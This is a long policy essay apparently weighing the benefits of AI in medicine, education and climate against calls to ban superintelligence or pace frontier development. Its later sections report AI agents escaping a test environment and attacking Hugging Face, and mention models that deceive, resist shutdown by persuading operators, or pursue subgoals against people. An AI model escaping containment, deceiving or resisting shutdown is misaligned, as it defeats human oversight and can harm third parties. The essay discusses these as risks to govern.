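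Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. Among the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

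This is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get worse. But the groups were tiny, and the margins of error around the two averages overlap. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. A larger trial, now under way, should enrol 320 patients and treat them for a year, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead researcher estimated then that approval would take three to four years from the start of the trial if all went well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI helped to find this molecule quickly, but the drug still needs years of testing in people.

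Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, may arrive sooner. It has beaten an approved competitor in a late-stage trial, as BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* reports. American regulators should decide on it in early 2027. How much credit AI deserves is open to dispute, because the company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* found that by October 2026 no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States.

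Some drugs discovered with AI have failed. One for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified, got no further than an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have succeeded more often than others in the first phase of testing, which mainly checks safety, but this advantage may not last into later phases, which test whether a drug works.

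### Whether efficiency turns into more care

Hinton bases his case for AI in medicine more on demand for care than on new drugs. He thinks that demand is almost unlimited, so doctors who became five times as efficient would provide five times as much care. On One Decision, he gave the example of a doctor on call who could tell you whether to worry about a spot on your finger that had grown slightly.

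Breast screening fits this argument well. With 44 percent fewer readings per woman, the same radiologists could screen almost 1.8 times as many women. The German study describes a shortage of radiologists at a time when new guidelines recommend also screening women in their late forties and early seventies, so the time AI saves has an obvious use. But a health service must still pay for the extra appointments and for the surgeons and other staff who treat the additional cancers. It could choose to spend less instead.

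In Kenya the need for more care is even greater. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Yet the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI might let clinicians see more patients if it drafted their notes, but the trial did not test this.

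AI can extend care further when it needs no specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which a specialised system examined the eyes of 900 people with diabetes for damage from the disease. Working alone, the system detected 87 percent of cases and correctly cleared 91 percent of the people without such damage. A clinic with no eye specialist could use such a system to decide whom to refer.

Some patients, however, need better care rather than more of it. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that in poorer countries, 60 percent of the deaths that medical care could have prevented are among people who had already reached the health system. Five times as much of the same care might not have saved them. Hinton's example has a similar weakness. People can already ask a chatbot about a spot on their finger at any hour, but the Oxford trial suggests that this access does not yet lead to better decisions.

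### Tutoring and learning

Researchers usually report the results of education trials in standard deviations, which compare the average gain with how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 62 percent of it.

The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested AI tutoring in Benin City, Nigeria. Several hundred students in their first year of senior secondary school could attend two 90-minute sessions a week after school for six weeks in 2024. They practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on the general-purpose model GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Students offered the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than students randomly left out of it, and 0.23 standard deviations higher in English alone.

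The researchers compared the gain over six weeks to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The figure is so large partly because students in such schools normally learn little in a year. The comparison group had no extra lessons, while students in the programme could get up to 18 more hours of English practice with a teacher in the room, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra hours. It does show that a cheap programme built around a chatbot can work where good teaching is scarce.

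The way students use AI can reverse the result. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then practised with their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Afterwards everyone took an exam without help.

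| Help during practice | Practice score compared with textbooks only | Exam score compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answers. The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who received them learned no more than those with textbooks, despite doing more than twice as well during practice. A school that judged either chatbot by students' homework would have overestimated how much it helped them learn.

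Another approach is to give the AI to the tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) tested a tool that used GPT-4 to suggest what a human tutor might say next. Students did not use the tool, so they could not ask it to do their work. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 American school students taking online mathematics lessons. Students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. It cost about $20 per tutor per year.

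All three trials were short and used models that are now out of date. The Nigerian programme lasted six weeks, the Turkish one had four sessions and the American one ran for about two months. None of them tested whether several years of schooling with AI leaves people better educated.

Hinton is relaxed about the risk to learning. On One Decision he compared chatbots to pocket calculators, which left children unable to multiply 11 by 12 in their heads but did them little harm. He expects chatbots to make people more knowledgeable, though he admitted that he tends to believe their answers when he probably shouldn't. The comparison works if the chatbot replaces a skill that nobody needs any more, but the Turkish students used it to do the reasoning that the lesson was meant to teach. Students who use a chatbot at home are often in the same position, with no teacher present and nothing to stop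 them from asking for the answer. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students through a problem step by step, but they can switch it off.

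## What AI does for and against the climate

Help with climate change is the third benefit in premise 3, and the hardest to test. Nobody can run a randomised trial on the world's emissions, and AI also adds to them, because many data centres get their electricity from coal and gas. The most detailed estimates of both the emissions AI could save and those it adds come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on energy. Most of its figures for savings describe what AI could do if people used it widely, while the measured results come from single projects.

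### Running a grid on wind and sun

Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, but the output of wind turbines and solar panels changes with the weather. An operator who expects too little wind may keep unneeded gas plants running and then have to switch turbines off. Better forecasts reduce this waste. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15 percent more accurate than earlier industry standards and has helped the grid use more of its wind power. The carbon such a model saves depends on what the operator would otherwise have burned.

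AI can also adjust electricity demand. In eight European countries, software automatically controls more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings. It can reduce their combined demand by 2 gigawatts when electricity is scarce. Much of this consumption probably moves to another hour, which helps the climate only if the electricity is cleaner then.

The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity in existing power lines. That would help where new wind and solar farms are waiting for a connection, but grid operators have yet to realise this potential.

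### Buildings, factories and vehicles

In buildings and factories, sensors record how equipment behaves, a model learns how energy use responds to different settings, and software chooses settings that waste less. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives these typical savings:

| Use of AI | Saving |
|---|---|
| Controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning | About 10% of energy |
| Choosing routes and driving more smoothly | 5–10% of fuel |
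| Improving the fuel mix in cement making | More than 2% of energy |
| Optimising energy-intensive industry in general | 2–6% of energy |

The IEA based its estimates on real cases, but companies tend to try AI first where they already have good sensors and data, so an average building or factory might save less. The savings are also smallest in industries whose plants use the most energy, such as steel and cement, because companies there have long had a strong reason to cut their fuel bills.

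### The search for materials

Better batteries and solar cells depend on finding new materials, and there are far too many candidates to make and test. Researchers have produced less than 0.01 percent of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar power cheaper. They usually narrow the candidates by calculating each material's properties from quantum mechanics, which takes a lot of computing. An AI model trained on known materials can estimate the same properties much faster.

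At one American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation and reduced years of screening to a few days. One candidate could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70 percent, but no cars use that battery yet.

The later steps take much longer. According to the IEA, energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to a first commercial product, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Even if AI halved both periods, a material discovered today would do little to reduce emissions by 2035.

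### Weather forecasts

AI can also limit the damage from a changing climate, and it has made the clearest progress in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate, in small time steps, how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over a few hours. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, and repeats this until the forecast reaches days ahead.

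The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, has run an AI forecasting model operationally since February 2025. By the centre's own comparison, the model outperforms its physics-based forecasts by up to 20 percent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces many forecasts from slightly different starting points to show how likely a storm or heatwave is.

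The AI model still depends on physics-based modelling, which helped reconstruct the weather records it learned from and helps the centre estimate the current weather at the start of each forecast. Its grid is also coarser, with points roughly 30 kilometres apart instead of 9, so it can miss local extremes. A more accurate forecast of a cyclone's track gives people more time to leave, if someone warns them and they have somewhere to go. None of this reduces emissions much, so the comparison with data centres below excludes it.

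### What data centres use and emit

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and that consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50 percent. In April 2026 the agency expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. By November its forecast was 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

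This growth comes despite rapid gains in efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If a simple AI answer replaced every ordinary internet search, those answers would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people now also ask AI to make videos, reason at length and act as agents, and such tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

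Data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA now expects these emissions to rise by 70 percent by 2030. A data centre's emissions depend heavily on its location. By 2030, coal should supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China, and gas about 60 percent in the United States, while renewables should supply nearly 70 percent of data centres' electricity in the European Union.

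The IEA projects that the electricity data centres use will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, or 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation. Its central projection a year earlier was 300 million tonnes, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The agency's analysts wrote in RiEnergia that the figure could reach 500 million if the world adopts AI rapidly. All these numbers include data centre work unrelated to AI, such as storing company records, but they leave out chip manufacturing because they cover only the electricity that data centres consume.

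### How much of the potential would have to come true

The IEA compares these emissions with its Widespread Adoption Case, a scenario in which industry, transport and buildings adopt existing AI applications across whole sectors and save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The IEA says this is around 4 percent of energy-sector emissions. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes another IEA passage that gives the figure as around 5 percent.

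The scenario assumes that companies and governments overcome most current obstacles. For example, 50 to 70 percent of road freight, depending on the country, would use AI to plan routes and manage vehicles. The scenario allows for some limits, such as poor digital infrastructure in many developing countries and the difficulty of refitting old cars. It leaves out any breakthroughs AI might bring.

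The share of the potential savings that must come true to offset data centre emissions is

share = data centre emissions ÷ potential savings

| Data centre emissions in 2035 | Share of the 1,400 million tonnes needed |
|---|---|
| 300 million tonnes (central figure, 2025) | 21% |
| 350 million tonnes (central figure, 2026) | 25% |
| 500 million tonnes (rapid adoption of AI) | 36% |

On the latest central estimate, realising a quarter of AI's potential emissions cuts would offset the emissions of every data centre, including those that existed before the AI boom. Offsetting only the growth since 2024, about 170 million tonnes, would take 12 percent. The IEA also calculated in 2025 that, to reach its break-even point, around a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15 percent of other light industry would have to adopt existing AI applications.

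These shares look modest, but the agency saw no momentum towards adoption on the scale its scenario assumes. It described the total effect of such applications on emissions as quite marginal so far and warned that it could still be marginal in 2035. Data centres are already producing emissions. The comparison is therefore between emissions that are largely on course to happen and reductions that depend on decisions millions of companies and households have not made.

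Much of what slows adoption has little to do with the quality of AI. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Only 43 percent of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which can supply the data a model needs, and just over a quarter of cars have a digital connection. Many utilities earn a regulated return on their investment in equipment, so they gain more from building a new power line than from buying software that lets an old one carry more. A more capable model might make up for missing skills, but people would still have to install the meters and change the regulations.

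*Green and intelligent* (2025), by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. This is much higher than the IEA's estimate, partly because it includes greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane from cattle. More importantly, the paper assumes that AI speeds up the switch to renewable power, alternatives to meat and dairy, and electric cars, whereas the IEA mainly counts energy saved by running things more efficiently.

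This makes their estimate depend even more on adoption. An air conditioner needs only a new controller to use less electricity, but a meat substitute cuts emissions only if people like it and can afford it. Stern and colleagues put data centre emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so between 7 and 50 percent of their estimated savings would have to be achieved to offset these emissions, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.

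The IEA's estimate of potential savings also leaves out AI's benefits to the power grid. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the agency's 2025 findings, reports that using AI to increase the use of renewables by 1 percent would cut emissions by 120 million tonnes by 2035, about a third of the data centre emissions now projected for that year. Even so, AI would contribute only modestly to limiting warming. Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

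### Rebound effects

When AI makes something cheaper or easier, people may use more of it. This rebound effect cancels part of the saving and sometimes all of it. If r is the fraction of the savings that rebound cancels, the break-even share becomes

share = data centre emissions ÷ (potential savings × (1 − r))

If data centres emit 350 million tonnes and there is no rebound, people would have to realise 25 percent of the potential savings to break even. That share rises to 50 percent if rebound cancels half the savings, and to 100 percent if it cancels three quarters. The IEA considers low and high rebound effects but does not estimate an upper limit, because nobody knows how people will respond.

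Driverless cars could use over 20 percent less fuel than ordinary cars by braking less and choosing better routes. But passengers who can work or sleep on the way may travel further, and some will switch from buses. If fuel use per kilometre fell by 20 percent and total distance rose by 25 percent, total fuel use would not change.

AI could also increase energy use by making the whole economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that such growth could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. Wide adoption of AI would save about 3 percent of final energy consumption, so the two effects are of similar size. The faster growth would also raise incomes, and cleaner electricity would reduce the emissions from the extra energy use. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than this growth does.

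### AI in oil and gas production

Oil and gas companies adopted advanced computing early. In 2000 they operated 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and by 2024 they had 24. They use AI to interpret underground surveys, simulate how oil and gas move through rock, and predict when equipment will fail. AI can also find methane leaks, often using satellites, so companies can repair them sooner. Faster repairs directly benefit the climate because methane is a powerful greenhouse gas.

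The other uses can make oil and gas cheaper to produce. As an illustration, the IEA calculated that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of oil would lead people to burn enough extra fuel to match the emissions of 20 million cars. If each car emits two to four tonnes a year, that is 40 to 80 million tonnes, or between a ninth and a quarter of the data centre emissions projected for 2035. The agency did not predict that AI would lower the price by this much. But its figure of 1,400 million tonnes covers only the places where people use energy, so it includes neither the extra oil nor the methane leaks that companies could prevent.

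### Which AI does the work

The models that save energy mostly differ from those causing the growth of data centres. The IEA identifies frontier models, which need a great deal of electricity for training and for answering users, as the main cause of that growth. The specialised models used in energy and science are usually smaller and typically use many orders of magnitude less energy.

| Application | AI that does most of the work |
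|---|---|
| Heating and cooling of buildings | Older, simpler machine learning |
| Wind and solar forecasts | Specialised models, some of them neural networks |
| Weather forecasts | Specialised neural networks |
| Search for materials | Specialised neural networks |
| Questions about technical documents and data | Large general-purpose models |

Two points weaken the climate part of premise 3 as an argument against stopping frontier development. The estimate of 1,400 million tonnes counts only existing applications, most of which would survive a ban on new frontier models. Such a ban would also avoid some of the expected growth in data centre emissions.

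Specialised and general-purpose AI are not completely separate, however. The transformer, which researchers invented for translating text, has since improved predictions of how materials behave. Methods from image generators help robots recognise objects, and language models increasingly help scientists and grid operators search large amounts of data. Specialised models might therefore improve more slowly if general-purpose research stopped.

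Supporters of continuing AI development can also point to possible breakthroughs that the IEA leaves out. A frontier model that helped make nuclear fusion practical, or found a much cheaper way to store electricity, could cut emissions far more than better-controlled air conditioners. AI already helps fusion researchers, but no one can say how likely such a breakthrough is or whether it would need a frontier model. The new technology would also have to spread from the laboratory to millions of homes and factories, which has usually taken decades.

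## Limits narrower than a ban on AI

Nearly all the measured benefits of AI come from existing models, many of them small and built for one job. Premise 3, that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, is therefore a strong objection to bans that cover these models but a weak one to bans that don't.

### Which benefits each ban would cost

In this table, each ban also takes away the benefits in every row below its own.

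| AI needed | Examples of benefits | Evidence | Ban that would remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Breast screening, tutoring, control of heating | Randomised trials and working projects | All AI |
| New specialised models | Drug candidates, battery materials, better weather forecasts | Some working systems, few finished products | Training any new model |
| New general-purpose models | Medical advice with fewer mistakes, agents that help scientists | Mostly extrapolation from today's models | New frontier models |
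| Superintelligence | Cures for all diseases, an end to ageing | Forecasts | Superintelligence only |

Most of Hinton's examples belong in the first row. Chatbots can already draft a health service's letters or give an opinion about a spot on a finger, so only a ban on all AI would end these uses, and few campaigners want one. A ban on training any new model would cause harm more slowly. Hospitals could keep their current software, but nobody could retrain it for a new type of scanner, and chemists would lose one of their fastest ways of searching for drugs and materials.

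The benefits lost to a ban on new frontier models are much harder to estimate. In the trials, doctors and Kenyan clinicians often gained little from a model because they did not act on its advice, and a better model would not by itself change that. But an AI agent that does research doesn't depend on a hurried clinician to act on its advice. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, and if this takes models well beyond today's, a ban would sacrifice far more than the trials suggest.

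A ban on superintelligence alone would leave the first three rows of the table unchanged, at least in principle. Anyone who opposes such a ban because of lost benefits has to point to cures that less capable AI could not find, and then weigh those cures against the danger of building superintelligence too soon.

### The cost of a year's delay

About 62 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion alive. Suppose some future AI would prevent a fraction x of these deaths. Delaying it by a year then costs 62 million × x lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so a small cut in the chance of extinction saves, on average, that fraction of 8.2 billion lives. The two are equal when

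cut in extinction risk = (62 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × x ≈ 0.76% × x

| Share of deaths the AI would prevent (x) | Lives lost in a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.008 percentage points (1 in 13,000) |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points (1 in 1,300) |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points (1 in 260) |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points (1 in 130) |

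These cuts are small compared with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. If delaying AI by a year for extra safety work reduced the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would be worth the delay even if the AI could have prevented every death in the world that year. If the AI could have prevented one death in ten, a reduction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be enough.

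Nobody can measure changes this small. Hinton told ABC Radio in September 2026 that an honest estimate of the risk lies well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). The calculation also leaves out how people use the year. If developers merely waited, the delay would lead to deaths and might not reduce the risk at all.

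The sum leaves out everyone not yet born, and counting them would make extinction far worse than 8.2 billion deaths. It also leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve without preventing deaths, other disasters that AI might help prevent, and any harm AI does short of extinction. It also counts all deaths equally. Many people who die each year are old, and curing one disease may give them only a few more years, whereas extinction would take decades from a typical person. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths therefore makes delay look less harmful, unless the AI also stops ageing.

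### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building superintelligence immediately, instead of never, then lengthens the average life if

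(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom also considers how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and usually finds that the best wait is less than ten years. It is short when research is very fast, because most of the danger is soon gone, and also when research is very slow, because waiting gains little. If the risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, the best choice in his model is never to build superintelligence.

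The short waits depend partly on a simplification. Bostrom's model gives people the same risk of dying every year, and an average of 40 remaining years then implies that 2.5 percent of them die each year. The actual figure is 0.76 percent, because most people alive today are far from old age. This matters because, in the simplest version of the model, further waiting lengthens the average life only while

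yearly fall in p > d × (1 − p) − 1/1,400

where d is the share of people who die each year. Suppose p starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is then about eight months if d is 2.5 percent, but about 11 years if d is 0.76 percent. The 11 years are somewhat too long, because people alive today would grow older and die at a higher rate during the wait. Even so, the model supports a much longer delay once it uses the real death rate.

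Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal, because he expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to test. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have that system, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. A prohibition on building superintelligence would rule this out. Supporters of a prohibition can reply that a superintelligent system is dangerous as soon as it exists if it can talk its operators out of switching it off, as Hinton fears.

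Better medicine from less advanced AI would strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence. Bostrom says a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. That favours narrow limits that let work on specialised medical AI continue. But he considers large early reductions in mortality unlikely, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people.

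Old and seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence than the young and healthy, so no date suits everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he says in a note with the forum version that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

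### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The statement that Hinton signed in October 2025 asks for a prohibition of unknown length, because ending it would depend on scientific agreement and public support. The statement does not specify how many scientists must agree, so a determined minority might be able to keep the prohibition in force for decades. Miotti lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the signatories.

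Alex Sobel's British bill has no such condition in its main prohibition, which covers developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under a rule that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, three days later. The signatories, who included 15 former ministers, asked him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

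The legislation that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the same month would have greater downsides, because it adds a general moratorium on AI development. While the moratorium lasted, Americans would lose many of the new models that could help doctors and scientists, as well as superintelligence.

ControlAI wants to avoid that loss, and has given congressional offices of both parties a draft that prohibits only superintelligence. In a statement quoted by volny.centrum.cz's *Britský nositel Nobelovy ceny varuje*, it says specialised AI for science and medicine supports growth and public services. ControlAI's position clearly leaves room for new specialised models, but it is less clear how much it leaves for the new general-purpose models that frontier companies mainly build.

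### Defining a system that nobody has built

A law against superintelligence needs a definition that a court can apply. Suppose the law prohibits any system that is much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Inspectors could test for this only after the developer had trained the system, when it might already be dangerous. A developer could also argue that the law allows a system that outdoes every scientist and programmer but is bad at a few minor tasks.

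Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by whether a system could subvert the authorities, rather than by comparison with human intelligence. But a system can get round controls without being superintelligent. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and hardly anyone would call them superintelligent. A court would have to decide how much subversion a system must be capable of to meet the definition, probably using tests that the system might try to cheat.

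Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Because this definition includes the danger, the ban is easy to defend but hard to enforce. A company confident that it could control its system would conclude that the ban did not apply to it. Bostrom leaves "superintelligence" undefined because his argument does not need a precise boundary, but a criminal law would need one.

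Even with a good definition, ordinary progress could lead to superintelligence. An improvement that makes a general-purpose model more useful to a cancer laboratory may also make it better at AI research. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If so, a developer could go from a legal model to an illegal one before regulators noticed.

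A cautious legislature would therefore draw the line well below superintelligence. The British bill does this by having the government monitor and restrict precursors, and the compute limits in the draft treaty serve the same purpose. But a lower line gives up more of the benefits of new general-purpose models. A ban on superintelligence can preserve most of those benefits only if lawmakers know roughly where the danger begins. If they don't, the safety margin may turn the ban into a freeze on frontier development, and its supporters would then have to defend that greater loss.

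The safety margin might still be justified. Suppose the models it rules out would have prevented 1 percent of deaths. By the earlier calculation, each year without them would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 13,000. People who think these models would cure most major diseases would need a far larger reduction to justify the same margin.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

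Amodei's September 2026 plan for "pacing the frontier" would let developers keep training new models, provided they take enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators confirm it. He was responding to the speed of recent progress and to a swarm's attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

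Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do behave in these ways, so researchers can learn more from extra time. Bostrom gives the same reason for pausing late.

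After the outside evaluators, the next step would be for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Wood notes that this would need government help, including exemptions from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggests five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds even better AI.

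A speed limit on AI self-improvement has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence because it restricts an activity that people can observe before a dangerous system exists. Hospitals, schools and most scientists could keep using AI. Regulators would still have to decide how much AI may contribute to AI research, which is difficult because AI already helps with so much of it.

Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Two of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, resemble those Hinton gave in July 2025. Amodei also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hinton says nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves.

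Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. This is the position of a stag hunt player who prefers joint restraint but will not stop alone. The offer requires nothing of him until others accept, so it is weak evidence of what he would give up, but an agreement could start from several such offers.

Critics object to pacing for different reasons. Miotti argues that slowing the approach to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true unless the extra time produces a reliable way to control superintelligence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares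 to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but expects research to continue at much the same speed. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggests that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, which would give them time to prevent misuse. But the public would wait longer for the benefits, and companies would keep using their best models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

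Governments have shown less interest than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The plan gives China some grounds for this suspicion, since it combines cooperation on safety with continued controls on chip exports.

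### A limit based on predicting text

Pacing AI development requires a way to measure how capable a model is. A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. An alternative measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

The model reads a passage of N tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

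perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement could require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models go below a set perplexity.

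Such a limit would apply to the finished model, however cheaply someone trained it. But inspectors would need access to the model to check the number, whereas they can estimate compute partly from chips and electricity.

Developers could also game the measure, for example by leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data so that the model predicts the test passages badly.

A more basic problem is that the limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results rather than for predicting text. This training can make a model much better at programming or mathematics while its perplexity stays the same or gets worse, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more capable without breaking the rule. Adding tests of programming, research and hacking would detect some of these gains, but developers would then have to agree on how to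 combine the scores.

### Hinton's position since Shanghai

Hinton can support a ban on superintelligence and keep most of his argument from July 2025. The benefits he lists in health care and education do not require superintelligence, so premise 3 gives him little reason to oppose the ban. He can also urge governments to stop competing while expecting them to continue.

Shortly after signing the statement, Hinton still had not turned against AI as a whole. When Bloomberg TV asked whether he would stop its development altogether if he could, he answered "I don't know", according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). He called the decision difficult because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can do tremendous good. He was asked to suppose that he could stop AI, so his answer concerned only whether its benefits were worth the danger. That answer was weaker than premise 3,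 that the benefits are too great to forgo.

In September 2026 he was more definite about superintelligence. When Sobel's bill appeared, he told The Times that developing it now would be very foolish, because scientists do not agree that it can be done safely and controllably. He told ABC Radio that Amodei's warning was sensible. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reports that he addressed a briefing for senators led by Sanders on 16 September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI may develop subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody is misusing it. Rules that only prohibit misuse would not remove that danger.

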